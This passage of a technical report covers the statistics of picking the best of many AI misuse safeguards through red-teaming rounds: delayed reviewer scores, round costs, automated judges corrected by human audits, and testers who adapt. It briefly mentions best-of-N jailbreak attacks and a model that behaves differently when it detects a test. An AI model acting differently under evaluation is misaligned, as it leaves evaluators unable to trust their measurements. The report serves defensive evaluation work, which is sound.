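With a fixed delay, the team doesn't need any results from the extra uses, so it can reduce its loss further by routing those attacks to the current leader instead of testing all survivors. After the first review, the leader is very probably the best candidate, so the later waits add almost no loss. The team still loses about 184 during the first wait, because it has no scores to go on. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since Lancewicki and colleagues prove that any method with a reasonable general guarantee loses at least half the average gap times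 the delay for some ordering of the candidates.

### Late, missing and unlabelled scores

A few very late scores can ruin an average delay. Yang and colleagues therefore give a second bound, based on the number of uses d(q) within which a share q of the scores arrive. To get m scores, a round needs about m/q uses plus a wait of d(q). The bound is

(regret bound without delay)/q + 2M × ln(T/δ)/q + M × d(q),

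and it holds for any q. Suppose 90% of scores arrive within 500 attacks and the rest take a year. Choosing q = 0.9 raises the first term by a ninth and makes the middle term about 110 for four rounds and δ = 5%. The year-long delays drop out entirely.

The same reasoning applies to scores that never arrive. If each score arrives with probability p, Lancewicki and colleagues bound the gap-dependent regret by about 1/p times its usual size, and they prove that no method can avoid this factor. A team whose reviewers can score only a random tenth of attacks therefore needs about ten times as many attacks to collect the same amount of evidence.

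If reviewers return fewer scores for some candidates, testing every candidate equally leaves less evidence about those candidates. Lancewicki and colleagues use a phased version of elimination that stops testing a candidate once it has enough scores for the current phase and continues testing the others. This version did better than ordinary elimination in a simulation where only 10% of the best candidate's results ever arrived.

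Scores can also arrive without showing which safeguard they belong to, for example if reviewers report only how many breaches they confirmed each day. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that a learner can handle this by running each candidate in long uninterrupted stretches and discarding the results that arrive between phases. The delay then adds a term of order K × d, which is 32,000 for 64 candidates and a delay of 500. Recording which safeguard faced each attack takes much less effort.

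A delay that depends on the verdict is a more serious problem. Reviewers may clear a blocked attack in minutes but spend weeks deciding whether a long, ambiguous answer was harmful. If one safeguard's failures tend to be ambiguous and another's are obvious, the first looks better than it is until its failures are reviewed. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated an extreme version with three candidates, in which the best one's successes and the others' failures arrived 5,000 uses late, and found that ordinary elimination dropped the best candidate.

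Their remedy is to compute two averages for each candidate, one counting all pending results as successes and the other counting them as failures. The learner drops a candidate only if its optimistic average, plus a margin for chance, is below another candidate's pessimistic average minus that margin. If 40 of 500 results are pending, the two averages are eight percentage points apart, so the learner can't distinguish close candidates until nearly all results have arrived. If the smallest gap is 0.1, the delay in their bound is the time by which 97.5% of results have arrived.

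This is a problem for Yang and colleagues' reduction, which ends a round as soon as enough scores have arrived. If breaches take longer to score, those scores will include too few breaches. A team should instead fix the attacks in advance and either wait for all their scores or treat the missing scores as unknown in the way just described.

### When the review queue sets the rounds

A live service often can't choose its round sizes. Suppose each round of review takes three weeks, 500 attacks arrive in that time, and reviewers start a new round as soon as they finish the last one. Each round then covers 500 attacks, so 10,000 attacks take 20 equal rounds.

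Qiao and Wu's merging rule postpones elimination until there are at least twice as many new results as in the previous stretch. This leaves the team with a few useful decisions, as it eliminates candidates when it has scores for 500, 1,500, 3,500 and 7,500 attacks. Qiao and Wu assume that a lot's scores are ready when the lot ends, but here the reviewers are always one lot behind, so each decision comes 500 attacks later.

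According to *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022), results stated in terms of the number of rounds are not comparable with those stated in terms of the length of a round or delay, so we can't simply treat an imposed round as a long delay and use the delay bounds directly. Qiao and Wu show that the bounds can differ greatly. A delay bound adds about K times the longest round to √(KT), while their own worst-case bound, √(αKT), depends on α, which compares each round with the trials before it.

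These figures are for two candidates and 10,000 attacks, and ignore constants and logarithms. If the rounds double in size from two attacks upwards, α is 2 and Qiao and Wu's bound is 200. The longest round contains 4,096 attacks, so the delay bound is about 8,300. With 20 equal lots of 500 attacks, the delay bound is about 1,140 and Qiao and Wu's is about 3,160. Their bound is higher only because no trials precede the first lot, which makes α 500. Counting the first lot separately, as at most 500, lowers their total to about 640.

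Reviewers may also be able to keep only a limited number of cases open. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, study a learner that can track at most C pending results and never learns the others. In their model the candidates don't have fixed block rates, and an adversary chooses every result in advance. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is then of order

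√(TK × (1 + d/C) + T × d × log K).

Seeing every result with a delay of 500 requires room for 501 open cases, but the regret keeps the same order with room for only about K/log K, which is 15 for 64 candidates. In the example, cutting the capacity from 501 to 15 raises the expression from about 4,700 to 6,500. Even 4,700 is several times the 1,300 that √(KT) + d gives for fixed block rates, because the delay multiplies T inside the square root instead of being added once.

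## How many rounds are worth their cost

Theorems about rounds bound the number of trials or the regret, with no penalty for using more rounds. By either measure an extra round never hurts, because a learner can always ignore its results. A team therefore can't choose M from the bounds alone. Thananjeyan and colleagues come closest to an answer, treating trials as the cost of a search and rounds as its duration. But they minimize trials for a given number of rounds, so their result shows how many more trials a search needs with one fewer round, not whether the extra round is worth running.

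A developer pays for both:

total cost = trial price × number of trials + round price × M.

As M rises, the number of trials falls and the second term grows. An extra round is worth adding if the trials it saves cost more than the round itself.

A round of evaluation requires set-up, coordination and waiting, and sometimes permission. Jin, Zhang and Zhou give the example of clinical trials, where every change of treatment policy would need separate approval.

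### The 64 candidates at $10 a trial

Suppose each trial costs $10, which pays for six minutes of an expert reviewer's time at $100 an hour. The table shows what the earlier plans for 64 candidates would cost. Those plans use the known gaps to place each trial where it is most useful.

| Rounds | Trials | Cost of trials | Saved by the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228,672 | $2,286,720 | – |
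| 2 | 44,477 | $444,770 | $1,841,950 |
| 3 | 25,724 | $257,240 | $187,530 |
| 4 | 25,724 | $257,240 | $0 |

The second round is worth its cost if a round costs no more than $1.84 million. The third is worth it only if a round costs less than about $188,000, and the fourth is never worth it.

These thresholds are proportional to the price of a trial. Testers' rewards in Anthropic's exercises were roughly 20 cents per attempt. If a trial cost only that much, the second round would save about $37,000 and the third only $3,750, which might not cover the cost of setting it up. Correlated attempts increase the savings. With the design effect of 4.8 from the earlier example, every plan needs 4.8 times as many attempts, and the third round saves about $900,000 at $10 per attempt.

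### A rule for unknown gaps

A team that doesn't know the gaps can use a geometric schedule with growth factor q, which gives each candidate at most about q times the trials it needs. Let G be the number of trials needed for the closest comparison divided by the number needed for the easiest. If gaps can range from Δ to 1, G is 1/Δ². The schedule has to cover a factor of G in M rounds, so q^M = G and q = G^(1/M).

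Let H be the total number of trials needed if every candidate left at exactly the right moment. Then

number of trials ≤ H × G^(1/M).

This is the deadline bound of Thananjeyan and colleagues with the tolerance ε replaced by the smallest gap. Their bound also contains constants and logarithms, which a team can absorb into H by calculating H from its own elimination margin.

Let B be the base trial cost, which is H times the trial price. The total cost is then at most

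B × G^(1/M) + round price × M,

and going from M rounds to M + 1 pays as long as

B × (G^(1/M) − G^(1/(M+1))) > round price.

The next table uses G = 100, which corresponds to a smallest gap of 0.1, and a base trial cost of $50,000. The last three columns give the total cost at three different prices per round.

| Rounds M | Trials only | Round price $50,000 | Round price $150,000 | Round price $500,000 |
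|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000,000 | $5,050,000 | $5,150,000 | $5,500,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 3 | $232,000 | $382,000 | $682,000 | $1,732,000 |
| 4 | $158,000 | $358,000 | $758,000 | $2,158,000 |
| 5 | $126,000 | $376,000 | $876,000 | $2,626,000 |

The best number of rounds is four, three and two, respectively. Making each round ten times as expensive only halves the best number. The exact number also matters little when rounds are cheap. At $50,000 each, running three or five rounds brings the total cost to at most 7% above the minimum.

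Smaller gaps require more rounds. With a tolerance of 0.02, G is 2,500, and the best numbers of rounds rise to six, four and three if the base trial cost stays at $50,000.

These results use a worst-case bound, which assumes that every candidate narrowly survives a review and stays for a whole extra round. If the reviews instead fall at random (on a logarithmic scale) relative to the moments when candidates could leave, the average excess is (q − 1)/ln q instead of q, or a factor of 2.4 instead of 4.6 for three rounds. The third round then saves about $77,000 instead of $268,000, and the fourth about $25,000 instead of $74,000. If a round costs $50,000, the team should stop at three rounds instead of four. If it costs $150,000, the team should stop at two, assuming that using only one round would still be far more expensive.

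The $5 million figure for a single round is the most exaggerated. It would be right only if nearly every candidate were so bad that a handful of trials could show it. For the 64 candidates, one round takes about nine times as many trials as the best three-round plan, rather than a hundred times as many.

An extra round can raise the guaranteed maximum number of trials for a particular list. With G = 100, δ = 5% and the geometric schedule, the 64 candidates take at most about 49,400 trials in two rounds, 74,500 in three and 35,800 in four. Three rounds do worse than two because the first two reviews, after 166 and 770 trials per survivor, come slightly too early to guarantee the removal of the groups that trail by 0.4 and 0.2. Moving those reviews to 224 and 894 trials per survivor lowers the three-round maximum to 25,724 trials, which cuts the maximum cost by almost $490,000 at $10 a trial.

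A team that doesn't know the gaps can't place its reviews this well, but it can write down several plausible lists of gaps, calculate the cost of a few schedules on each, and choose one that does reasonably well on all of them. It should use likely trial numbers as well as guaranteed ones. The quadrupling schedule's guarantee for the 64 candidates was 92,000 trials, but the test would almost certainly end within 23,000, a difference of $690,000.

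### Paying for a better choice

If a team has already paid for its trials, extra rounds improve its accuracy instead of saving it money. The earlier team had 24,000 trials and 64 candidates, with the runner-up trailing the best by 0.05 and the others trailing it by 0.2. Its probability of a wrong choice was about 9% with one round, 0.3% with two and 0.1% with three.

Suppose the chosen safeguard will face a million attacks, and choosing the runner-up instead of the best lets through 50,000 more of them. On average, the second round prevents about 8.7% of these, or 4,350 successful attacks, and the third prevents about 100. If a round costs $150,000, the second is worth its cost when preventing a successful attack is worth more than about $34, and the third when it is worth more than about $1,500. A developer might well pay $1,500 to prevent a detailed answer about a biological weapon, but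 probably not to prevent an insulting poem.

### When reviewers can score only so many trials

The cost formula assumes that a round can be as large as the team likes. Thananjeyan and colleagues make the same assumption, which suits their example of cloud computing, where a customer can rent more machines for an hour and pay only for the time used. They contrast this with earlier work, including that of Grover and colleagues, in which the learner can run only a fixed number of trials at once and tries to finish in as few rounds as possible. Human review is closer to the second case, because expert reviewers are scarce and a developer can't hire 200 of them for three weeks and then let them go.

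Suppose the reviewers can score 8,000 trials every three weeks, which at six minutes a trial is full-time work for about seven people. A stage with more trials than that has to be split into lots, each with its own round price and three-week wait. The table uses a round price of $200,000.

| Stages of elimination | Lots of up to 8,000 | Weeks of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 87 | $8,086,720 |
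| 2 | 6 | 18 | $1,644,770 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | $1,057,240 |

Without the limit, a third stage wouldn't be worth its $200,000 cost, because it would save only $187,530 in trials. With the limit, it also saves two lots, for a total saving of $587,530, and the project ends six weeks sooner. The limit means the team needs more rounds, but it also makes elimination more valuable, because each unnecessary trial takes one of the limited places in the queue.

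When all lots are full, the $200,000 price of a round is spread over 8,000 trials, which effectively adds $25 to the $10 that each trial already costs. The lots come back separately anyway, so the team might as well look at the results after each one. Planning for four looks instead of three raises the required number of trials by only about 3%.

Jia and colleagues provide a bound for a fixed number of uses n, shared among K candidates whose quality is spread fairly evenly. If the learner eliminates candidates at ℓ levels, the average loss per use is of the order of

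(K/n)^(ℓ/(ℓ + 2)),

leaving out logarithms. With 100 uses per candidate and all constants set to 1, this gives 0.22 for one level, 0.10 for two, 0.06 for three and 0.05 for four. Most of the improvement again comes from the first few rounds. The bound is an average over possible lists, so it is less pessimistic than the worst-case rule, but it doesn't apply to a list with a dozen near-copies at the top.

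### Set-up costs and delay in sequential statistics

Statisticians studied the cost of stages before bandit theorists did. Lorden (1983), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Three-Stage Hypothesis Tests*, showed that a three-stage test can be as efficient as a fully sequential one when the allowed error probabilities tend to zero, but a two-stage test can't. The three-round result for best-arm identification has the same form, and both results are weak guides here because a developer's δ is nowhere near zero. Bartroff (2007), in *Asymptotically Optimal Multistage Tests of Simple Hypotheses*, assigns a cost to each stage as well as each observation, as the cost formula here does. Bartroff varies the stage sizes to bring the combined cost of sampling and errors close to its minimum when the costs per stage and per observation are both small. But the test chooses between two fully specified possibilities,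 so it fits a team that already knows two block rates and only has to find out which candidate has which.

The number of rounds worth running also depends on how long results take to arrive. *A Bayesian Decision Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) weighs the expected benefit of adopting a new medical technology against the cost of sampling. Depending on the delay and the experimenter's prior beliefs, the best plan may be to run no experiment, run one of fixed size, or sample sequentially. When the delay is long, stopping early saves little, as in the trial simulations by Mukherjee and Wason. A red-team exercise that pauses during reviews avoids this problem but takes longer to finish.

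### What a week of waiting is worth

The round price therefore has two parts:

round price = set-up cost + review delay × value of a week.

With ten testers and three-week reviews, the two-round plan for the 64 candidates finishes 3.1 weeks earlier than the one-round plan and costs $1.84 million less in trials. Placing a higher value on time therefore strengthens the case for the second round.

The third round saves $187,530 on trials but delays the result by about 2.4 weeks. Even with no set-up cost, it is worth running only if a week is worth less than about $79,000. If reviews took three days, the third round would shorten the project, and it would be worth running at any value of time as long as the set-up cost was less than the saving on trials.

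A recent decision by Anthropic gives some idea of how much a week can be worth to a large developer. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Amodei's example was that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet at the standard it thought more capable models required. The launches were thus waiting for safeguards. (The six weeks belong to a separate decision. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company postponed the training of its next-generation model by at least that long to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay in January.)

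Anthropic took in $17 billion in a quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a more recent annual rate, equal to about $1.6 billion a week. Each week of the pause costs far less than that, because customers keep paying for the existing models. The company loses only the additional revenue that the new models would have brought in, minus the cost of serving them. No published figure exists for this loss. If the new models would have raised revenue by 1%, each week of delay would cost the company $13 million to $16 million in sales.

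The price of trials hardly matters next to sums like these. The third round stops being worthwhile once a week of delay costs $79,000, which is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's weekly revenue. A developer whose launch depends on the comparison should therefore choose the fastest plan it can staff rather than the cheapest.

With ten testers, the fastest plan has two rounds and takes 7.5 weeks. With 100 testers, one round takes 3.8 weeks and two take 6.1. The single round saves 2.4 weeks but costs an extra $1.84 million in trials, which is worthwhile if a week is worth more than about $770,000. It would also need about 190 full-time reviewers to score its 228,672 trials within three weeks at six minutes each, while the larger round of the two-round plan needs about 25. Cutting review time from three weeks to three days would help more than adding testers or dropping a round. It would shorten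 the two-round plan with ten testers by 5.1 weeks, worth about $67 million at $13 million a week.

The estimate of 1% is a guess, and revenue is only part of what a delay costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A lost lead could cost more than a few weeks' sales. But he also argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, and a company that believes this will count part of the wait as a benefit. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although one morning's trading in a newly listed company can't show what a week of delay is worth.

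The pause also differs from the 64-candidate problem because Anthropic was waiting for better classifiers, and more rounds of testing can't improve the candidates if they all fall short. For a service that is already running, the value of a week includes the attacks that a better safeguard would have blocked during that week.

Waiting costs money only when something depends on the result. If the model won't be ready for another ten weeks for other reasons, the three-round plan with ten testers, which takes 9.9 weeks, delays nothing. The third round then costs only the set-up, and the $188,000 threshold applies again.

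## Cheap automated scoring before costly human review

Human review accounts for most of the cost of a trial and causes the three-week wait. An automated judge can score the same answers within minutes. If it scored the early rounds, a team could drop weak candidates without waiting and save its reviewers for the candidates that are hard to tell apart. The safety of this approach depends more on whether the judge errs equally for every candidate than on how often it errs.

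### When judge scores can't rank the candidates

Suppose the judge marks a share m of successful attacks as blocked and a share f of blocked attacks as successful. A candidate with true block rate b then gets an average score of

b × (1 − f) + (1 − b) × m = m + b × (1 − f − m).

If m and f are the same for all candidates and add up to less than 1, the judge still ranks the candidates correctly but shrinks the gaps between them. With m = 15% and f = 5%, every gap shrinks by a fifth, so the team needs about 1.6 times as many trials, which adds little cost at a cent per verdict.

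It is a different matter if the errors vary between candidates. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study companies that choose between customer-service set-ups with the help of an automated judge, but their model fits safeguards equally well. They prove that no method can reliably find the best candidate from judge scores alone if the judge's bias may differ between candidates. Their proof needs only two candidates, here called A and B:

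| | Judge marks as blocked | Truly blocked, of those marked blocked | Truly blocked, of the rest | True block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% |

If we swap the two rows, B becomes the better candidate, but the judge's scores still look like tosses of a fair coin for both candidates. A method that picks A with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first case and p in the second, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Even a million more scores would not help, because both candidates average 50% in either case.

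### How often judges and reviewers agree

On simple verdicts, recent AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct and had three people check 1,000 of the responses for refusals. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.86 and 0.87 against the human consensus on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Pairs of people scored 0.85 to 0.89. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. On the 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

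Automated graders and people agree less often on answers that a safeguard has only partly stopped. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers produced under combinations of jailbreak defences. The person counted 494 breaches, and the automated graders counted 402. Most of these answers were hard cases, on which the main grader had given conflicting verdicts or abstained. But even on a sample where that grader's verdicts were unanimous, the person agreed with them only 79% of the time.

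*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. People labeled 6,642 answers that one judge had marked as harmful in attacks on four open models, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On the same answers, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The sample leaves out everything the first judge had marked as safe, including most plain refusals. Those are easy to score for any safeguard, so these judges would do much better on a full set of trials. But the comparison between two good safeguards depends on the answers that look harmful.

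False alarms also accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts. One attack in that study, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, 10,000 attempts produce about ten false breaches, and even a safeguard that blocked every attempt would almost certainly count as broken.

The size of the error also depends on which model wrote the answer. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge's scores matched human ones especially poorly on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, and the attack success measured by two newer judges differed by about 30% for those models. Candidate safeguards that change the prompt or the training also change the style of the answers, so the judge's error may well differ between candidates.

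### Why high agreement doesn't settle the ranking

Suppose safeguard A blocks 95% of attacks and safeguard B blocks 93%. The automated judge detects every attack that gets past A but misses two in five of those that get past B, perhaps because B's failures are long, hedged answers. The measured block rates are then 95% for A and 95.8% for B, so the judge wrongly ranks B above A. Across both safeguards, the judge agrees with reviewers on 98.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.86, which matches the best published figures.

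An automated judge can easily reach high agreement with human reviewers, because most attacks fail and almost any judge scores those correctly. The ranking of safeguards depends on the few attacks that succeed. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people called 136 of 300 answers unsafe and the judge called 150 unsafe, and describes these results as closely consistent. They are close enough for a rough estimate of how safe a model is, but the difference of almost five percentage points is larger than the gap between many good safeguards.

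The most direct test of rankings concerns users' preferences rather than safety. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare the answers of nine chatbots in 4,000 contests on which users had already voted. The match between each judge's ranking and the users' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders), ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The two best judges had low agreement with users on single verdicts (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30), so a judge can rank systems well despite low agreement if its errors don't favour particular systems.

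Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots, the three weaker judges out of five failed to settle on the users' preference for 26% to 70% of the pairs. A second judge is also an unreliable check. The two best judges agreed on all 23 pairs where users had a clear preference, but both were wrong about one of them. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against jailbreaks, warns that an improvement under one judge may disappear under another.

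### Correcting the judge with random audits

Ao and colleagues keep the judge but have people check some of its verdicts. Their method works as follows:

1. Test a candidate with one attack and let the judge score the result. Call the score F.
2. Choose a probability π of sending this case to a reviewer. It may depend on the attack, the score and all earlier results, but it must never fall below a fixed floor. Record it.
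3. Draw a random number to decide. If the case goes to a reviewer, call the reviewer's score Y and record the correction (Y − F)/π. Otherwise the correction is 0.
4. Estimate the candidate's block rate as the average of F plus the average correction.
5. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. Stop when the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others. Until then, test the leader and its strongest challenger again.

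Dividing by π is called inverse propensity weighting. A case with a one-in-ten chance of review stands for ten such cases, so its correction counts ten times. The estimate is then right on average, however inaccurate the judge is. The floor matters because the team can't correct errors in kinds of cases it never reviews.

Suppose the judge marks 960 of 1,000 attacks as blocked and 40 as successful. The team reviews all 40 and a random one in ten of the 960, which is 96. Reviewers find that 5 of the 40 were really blocked and that 3 of the 96 really succeeded. The corrected block rate is (960 + 5 − 3 × 10)/1,000 = 93.5%. Simply averaging the 136 human verdicts would give 72%, because the team reviewed every attack marked successful but only a tenth of those marked blocked. Ao and colleagues show that such averages can reverse a ranking. In their example the true rates are 50% and 62.5%, but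 with a floor of 10% the averages settle at about 70% and 32%.

### How many reviews the judge saves

If the team audits a random share ρ of all cases, the variance of one corrected score is v + e × (1/ρ − 1). Here v = b × (1 − b) is the variance of a human verdict, and e is the share of cases on which judge and reviewer disagree. For the same precision, the team therefore needs

ρ + (1 − ρ) × e/v

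times as many human reviews as it would without a judge. The table uses ρ = 10%.

| Block rate | Judge and reviewer disagree on | Attacks, relative to human review only | Human reviews, relative to human review only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2.8 times | 28% |
| 90% | 5% | 6.0 times | 60% |
| 95% | 5% | 10.5 times | 105% |
| 99% | 1% | 10.1 times | 101% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.9 times | 19% |

The judge saves no human labels once it errs as often as the safeguard fails. Better estimators can save some even with such a judge. However, Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that correcting a judge's bias can never save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

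Targeted audits help most when failures are rare. Ao and colleagues show that the best probability of auditing a case is proportional to the square root of the judge's average squared error on cases of that kind. Suppose the judge flags 130 of 10,000 attacks as successful, 78 of them correctly, and misses 20 other successful attacks. The team should then review flagged cases about 14 times as often as the rest. If attacks and judge scores cost nothing, a team using random audits would need 74% as many reviews as a team without a judge, and a team using targeted audits would need 29% as many.

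### What the experiments found

The paper by Ao and colleagues has two versions with different experiments. The March 2026 version prices a judge's verdict at $0.01 and a human review at $0.20. In a simulation with four candidates and a smallest gap of 0.1, the average total cost was $15.52 with random audits and $8.09 with targeted ones. A method using only judge scores never found the best candidate when the judge's bias differed between candidates.

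The same version reports three tests on real text:

| Task | Candidates | Share of cases audited | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the priority of support tickets | 3 | 10% | 40 of 40 runs |
| Routing and classifying tickets | 6 | 6% to 50% | 75% to 85% of runs |
| Comparing chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of conversations | 6 | various | 32% of runs |

In the ticket-priority test, where the best candidate led by about 0.17, audits cost 90% less than reviewing everything. In the routing test, two candidates tied for best, so choosing either counts as correct. They led the next candidate by only about 0.015. The chatbot test had close candidates and a judge that may have valued different qualities from the human raters. Random guessing would have been right 17% of the time. Choosing among safeguards that perform similarly is probably more like the last two tests than the first.

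These results show how often the method picks well, but not that it can prove its choice cheaply. At a 10% audit rate, $15.52 pays for about 520 scored trials. With that many trials, the intervals in the paper's theorem would still be wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1, so the simulation apparently used narrower ones. In the November 2026 version, none of 1,000 runs with four candidates had stopped within 2,000 steps.

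This is because the intervals allow for the largest possible correction, which is 10 when the floor is 10%. For four candidates, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 5%, the November formula gives about five million scored trials of each of the top two before the method is certain to separate them. That means 500,000 human reviews per candidate, compared with about 106,000 by the same formula if people review everything. A team should use intervals based on the observed variance instead.

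A team with two or three rounds of human review also doesn't need intervals that hold at every moment. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops narrower intervals of this kind, which remain valid however accurate the judge is. On chatbot comparisons, its method needed about 870 human labels to estimate one average to within 0.05, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. But a team that looks at its results only once can get a 95% interval of that width from 385 randomly chosen labels, without any judge. Two or three looks are much closer to that case, and the team can divide δ among them.

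### One review for several candidates

The November version adds a way to save reviews that doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. Sometimes one human label can score several candidates. Ao and colleagues tested four set-ups that sort bank customers' questions by topic. Once a person has named a question's correct topic, the team knows which of the four got it right.

The four set-ups gave the same answer to 338 of the 385 questions, so labels for those questions couldn't affect the comparison. The team needed 222 labels on average to find a set-up within one percentage point of the best when it sampled questions at random, and 28 when it sampled only questions on which the set-ups disagreed. Choosing among those questions using the judge's confidence scores and the pattern of disagreement lowered the number to 24.

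Filters that read a model's answers fit this scheme. A team can store the unprotected model's answers to a set of attacks and run all 64 filters on them. A reviewer can then score every filter on an answer by judging once whether that answer is harmful, and can skip answers that all the filters pass or all block. By Hoeffding's bound, about 6,300 answers are enough to find the best of 64 filters in one round if the smallest gap is 0.1. If every filter needed its own reviews, one round would take 200,512 reviews.

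The scheme doesn't work for prompts or training changes, because each one produces different answers. Stored attacks also leave out attackers who change their approach when a filter stops them.

### When audits come back late

In the March version, Ao and colleagues show that the intervals remain valid if the team leaves pending reviews out of the average correction and widens the interval by

(number of pending reviews) / (audit floor × number of trials).

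With 1,000 trials, a floor of 10% and 100 reviews pending, this widens the interval by 1 on each side, which makes it uninformative. With 10 reviews pending, it adds 0.1 on each side. A team that sends out all its reviews at once therefore has to wait for nearly all of them to come back, and the judge doesn't shorten that wait.

Ao and colleagues also prove that if no review takes longer than a fixed time, delays postpone the decision by at most that time. This result assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the verdict, which may not hold for ambiguous answers. In 60 test runs, the method always picked the better of two models and usually stopped no more than three steps late. But the test was very easy, because one model was right every time and the other only 7% of the time. Ao and colleagues warn in the November version that sending more cases to review can create a backlog, which delays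 the evidence the team needs to stop.

### When the judge's error has a known limit

Judge scores alone can be enough if the team knows a limit on the judge's error. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that can test each candidate in several ways, which differ in price and accuracy. For each way, the learner knows a limit, ζ, on how far the average score can be from the true average. For human review, ζ is 0.

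They prove that there are problems on which any method must spend at least on the order of

ln(1/δ) × (sum over candidates of the lowest value of price / (remaining gap)²).

For an inferior candidate, the remaining gap is the best candidate's true block rate minus the highest true block rate the inferior one could have, given its average score and ζ. If this gap is zero or less, that scoring method can't rule the candidate out, however many times it is used. Suppose a candidate's true block rate is 0.1 below the best and ζ is 0.05. If the automated judge is unbiased for this candidate, the remaining gap is 0.05. If the judge overrates it by 0.05, the gap is zero and only human review can rule the candidate out.

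Automated scoring is the better choice when its remaining gap, divided by the square root of its cost per trial, is larger than the same ratio for human review. Including about 20 cents for the attack, a trial costs $0.21 with an automated judge and $10.20 with a human reviewer. The judge is therefore better whenever its remaining gap is more than about a seventh of the true gap.

Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, proved a tighter lower bound and gave a method that reaches it as δ tends to zero. With two candidates, the ideal plan almost always scores each candidate in only one way. They first stated this for any number of candidates, but later corrected the claim because their proof covers only two.

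### How many human rounds remain

If the judge scores all candidates and its error is at most ζ for each, the best candidate's average score can trail the highest average by at most 2ζ, apart from chance. The first round is safe if the team drops only candidates that trail by more than 2ζ plus the usual margin w. Because the judge may also score a weak candidate too high, this rule is guaranteed to remove a candidate only if its true gap from the best is greater than 4ζ.

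In the example with 64 candidates, an automated judge with ζ = 0.05 can remove the 55 weakest, which trail by 0.4, after 894 trials of each of the 64. These 57,216 trials cost about $12,000. People then review the other nine in two rounds, with 8,046 reviews in the first and at most 5,358 in the second. The earlier plan took 25,724 human reviews over three rounds.

The rule's weak point is that ζ, the limit on the judge's error, is hard to establish. Showing that the judge disagrees with reviewers on at most 5% of cases for each of the 64 candidates would take about 140 reviews per candidate with no disagreements. That is 8,960 reviews in all, and collecting them would require a round of human evaluation. The team could assume a limit instead, but the two judges in *MultiBreak* are a reason for caution. If they differed by 30 percentage points, at least one of them was off by at least 15.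 With ζ = 0.15, the rule isn't guaranteed to remove even the candidates that trail by 0.4.

An inexpensive spot check can catch the error if the judge drops the best safeguard. In the first human round, reviewers can also score 30 attacks on each of the 55 dropped candidates, which adds 1,650 reviews but no waiting. Suppose the best safeguard blocks 90% of attacks, the other dropped ones block 50%, and the team readmits any that blocks at least 21 of the 30. If the judge has dropped the best candidate, the check will miss it about once in 2,000 times. It will also readmit about one weak candidate on average. The total is then roughly 15,000 human reviews in two rounds. This saves about $95,000 after paying for the judge's round. It also saves the price of one round and three weeks of waiting.

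The automated judge can't replace the last human round in the same way. Removing the runner-up, which trails by 0.1, would require an error limit below 0.025 for both finalists, and confirming that limit takes about as much human review as comparing them directly. So for most lists, the judge saves only the human round that removes hopeless candidates. The exception is filters tested on stored answers, because a single human round can be enough for all of them.

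## When attackers adapt, safeguards change and winning scores are inflated

The proof that elimination keeps the best safeguard assumes that each candidate's block rate is constant. Testers who have had three weeks to study their failures return with better attacks, so the rates may differ between rounds one and two. Engineers also repair safeguards between rounds, and the model behind a safeguard may behave differently when it detects a test.

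### When testers learn between rounds

Suppose safeguard A blocks 90% of attacks in round one and B blocks 60%. Testers then find a trick that lowers A's rate to 50% but leaves B's at 60%. After 224 trials of each, the elimination rule has almost certainly dropped B, so the team never learns that B is now the better choice.

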